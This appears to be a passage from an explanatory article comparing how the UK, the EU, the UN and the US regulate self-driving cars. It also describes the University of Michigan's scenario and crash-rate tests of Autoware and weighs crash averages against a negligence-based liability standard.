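Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains both kinds of test. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines driving "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so one offence does not automatically disqualify a vehicle.

Ministers must also issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for Britain's roads to be safer with them than without them. The first aim is stricter than the EU's comparison with manual driving because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo's published comparisons with the average driver would not be enough to show that its vehicles meet it.

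To make roads safer overall, an authority would need measurements of traffic as a whole, which hardly exist yet. A robotaxi fleet could have fewer crashes per mile than careful drivers and still increase the number of injuries if it added enough empty miles or drew passengers away from trains.

As of June 2025, the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to start the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no vehicle can be fully authorised yet. The Act also provides for continuous monitoring and for independent inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

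### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they need no federal approval before selling them. The standards cover matters such as brakes and airbags but not how an automated system drives, so a company can put a robotaxi on the road without showing the federal government any scenario tests or a crash rate.

US federal oversight begins after deployment, when companies must report crashes under the Standing General Order and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In practice, NHTSA evaluates single situations, since a recall concerns a particular failure, such as passing a stopped school bus. No federal rule requires a fleet's average crash rate to be below that of human drivers.

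States fill part of the gap. California requires permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend or restrict them, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. Other states require much less, so the same car may need extensive paperwork in one state and almost none in another.

The United States voted for the UN template, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process and may decline to adopt all or part of the rules. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, work zones and emergency responders. The public can comment until July 2027, so binding rules based on this work are probably years away.

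| Rules | Average over driving | Conduct in single situations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Possible, as one way to show careful driving | Yes | Adopted by vote, not yet in force |
| EU 2022/1426 | Yes, compared with manual driving | Yes | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UK Act of 2024 | Yes, for careful drivers and for road safety overall | Yes | Law, but full scheme planned for 2027 |
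| US federal law | No | Yes, through defects and recalls | In force, with no approval before launch |

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for each, and the reasoning that connects them. UN Regulation No. 185 requires a safety case. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the regulation takes this approach instead of setting a single performance figure that every system must reach.

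A good safety case shows which claim depends on which kind of evidence. Part of one for a robotaxi might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Check after launch |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids collisions in cut-ins that a careful driver would avoid | Simulations and track tests | Logs of real cut-ins |
| The tests cover the cut-ins that happen in this city | Recordings of local traffic | Share of real cut-ins outside the tested range |
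| The fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers | An estimate from scenario frequencies and test results | Injury crashes per million miles |
| The company finds and corrects faults quickly | Audit of its procedures | Time from the first incident to a working correction |

This layout makes a weak argument easier to spot. If the only evidence for the injury claim is a 100% pass rate in simulation, the auditor can ask how the company inferred the claim from that rate. The layout also shows which claims new data should change. The violations after Waymo's school-bus recall would count against the last claim even though they did not change the injury rate.

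The main weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writes it and chooses its claims. People who want to launch a product tend to look for evidence that supports those claims. An auditor can check every claim and still overlook a missing one, such as a claim about how the cars behave when traffic lights fail across a city.

Several standards support parts of this work. UL 4600, an American standard, provides methods for assessing a safety case. ISO 34502 provides a framework for scenario-based testing, which mainly supports claims about how a system behaves in single situations. The broader ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on design, testing and the period after deployment for Level 3 and 4 systems, according to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*. It exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it appeared. The authority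 still decides how much risk is acceptable.

### The University of Michigan's two-part assessment

The Michigan assessment of Autoware.Universe combines both kinds of evidence before deployment. Testers outside the company can run the assessment without access to the system's software.

The Behavioral Competency Test covers 14 skills in preset scenarios. For cut-ins, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake for each combination of gap and relative speed. They graded the combinations by how rarely human drivers brake that hard. The high-risk cases require harder braking than in 99% of the recorded cut-ins. They left out cases harder than any the human drivers had managed, and ran each remaining case three times. A car that collides in any run fails that skill and therefore the whole test.

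| Skill | Runs | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 108 | 0% | Pass |
| Stopping for a pedestrian at a crossing | 150 | 0% | Pass |
| Responding to a traffic light | 120 | 0% | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Responding to a car that enters a roundabout | 222 | 46% | Fail |
| Responding to an oncoming car that drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% | Fail |
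| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 99 | 79% | Fail |

The system had no collisions in 108 cut-ins, but by the rule of three, its true collision rate in this set of cases could still be as high as 2.8%. That is slightly higher than the rate at which it failed the left turn, so the difference between passing and failing is less clear than it looks. The failures with pedestrians and oncoming cars, however, are far too frequent to be due to chance.

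The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate. The team simulated the streets of Mcity, the university's test track, and filled them with virtual drivers based on real ones. On their own, these drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps among them, and the team used importance sampling to make the virtual drivers behave dangerously more often. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 3,000 per million miles, 1,000 times the human rate.

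The results of both parts indicated that the system was far from ready. In both parts, Autoware often failed to give way at roundabouts when another driver pushed in, apparently because it had the right of way and reacted only once the other car was in its path.

Autoware made the right decision at traffic lights in all 120 runs of the competency test, but in simulated traffic it stopped at a green light and blocked the junction. It had predicted that a car on the cross street would keep going, because its prediction software did not take that car's red light into account. The simulated traffic also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout whenever another vehicle was in one particular position. Autoware's developers corrected this second fault after the team reported it. A preset test could have found either fault, but only if someone had thought to include the situation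 that caused it.

A developer can see at once from the competency test that the system handles pedestrians badly. The crash rate may hardly reflect this weakness, since all the crashes the team describes in the simulated traffic are between vehicles.

The team gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, so the results of both parts exclude errors from its cameras and other sensors. The real crash rate could be even higher. On the physical track, the team tested two skills of a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software. The car passed all ten cases, which shows that the method works on a commercial car but is only weak evidence of how safe the Tesla is.

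### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

Autoware failed both parts, so nobody had to decide which mattered more. The decision is also fairly easy when a system passes its scenario tests but crashes more often than human drivers, because the tests have evidently missed something. The disputed case is a fleet that has a good crash rate but does something a careful driver would not.

Phil Koopman argues that a good average does not excuse negligent driving. A person who runs a red light and injures somebody can't escape liability by pointing to 20 years without a crash, because liability depends on what the driver did on that occasion. In a 2023 paper, Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose the same standard for automated cars. When such a car causes a crash, a court would ask whether an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have avoided or reduced the harm. If so, the manufacturer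 would be liable, however good its crash statistics. Koopman and Widen accept crash rates as a long-term measure of whether automation was a good choice for society, but consider them weak evidence for deciding to deploy it.

An average crash rate can hide a greater risk to one group, such as children near school buses. Without liability for each case, a company would also have less reason to correct a fault that barely affects its crash rate.

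The usual reply, as in RAND's argument for early deployment, is that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on injury crashes. For the types of crash in its table, Waymo's cars had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers would have had about 3.4. Suppose a regulator stops a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, half of them without passengers. The fleet would have had about one injury crash a week. If all the passengers switch to cars, people drive the other million miles and have about 3.4. The ban then causes about 2.4 extra injury crashes a week, if Waymo's benchmark is right.

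Koopman's standard also becomes hard to apply as a condition for staying on the road. If careful drivers make a serious mistake once in 100,000 miles and the robotaxis once in a million, the fleet would still make two in the two million miles it drives each week, all under one company's name. If a regulator stopped the fleet after each mistake, the drivers who replaced it would make ten a week while driving only half as many miles.

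But liability and permission to drive are separate decisions, so a court can make a company pay for a negligent crash while its cars stay on the road. This addresses much of Koopman's concern without any delay. The reply about lost lives is also weaker than it seems, because a regulator can often restrict only the situation that the cars handle badly instead of stopping the whole fleet. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, which would have affected a small part of its driving. By the same estimate, such a restriction on 2% of the miles would lead to about one extra injury crash every five months.

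A narrow restriction works only if someone knows where the fault occurs. If a car hits a pedestrian and nobody can explain why, the regulator has to either suspend the whole fleet or let all of it keep driving. The regulator should then give more weight to the crash rate, if the fleet has driven enough miles on the same kinds of road, with the same software, for the rate to be reliable.
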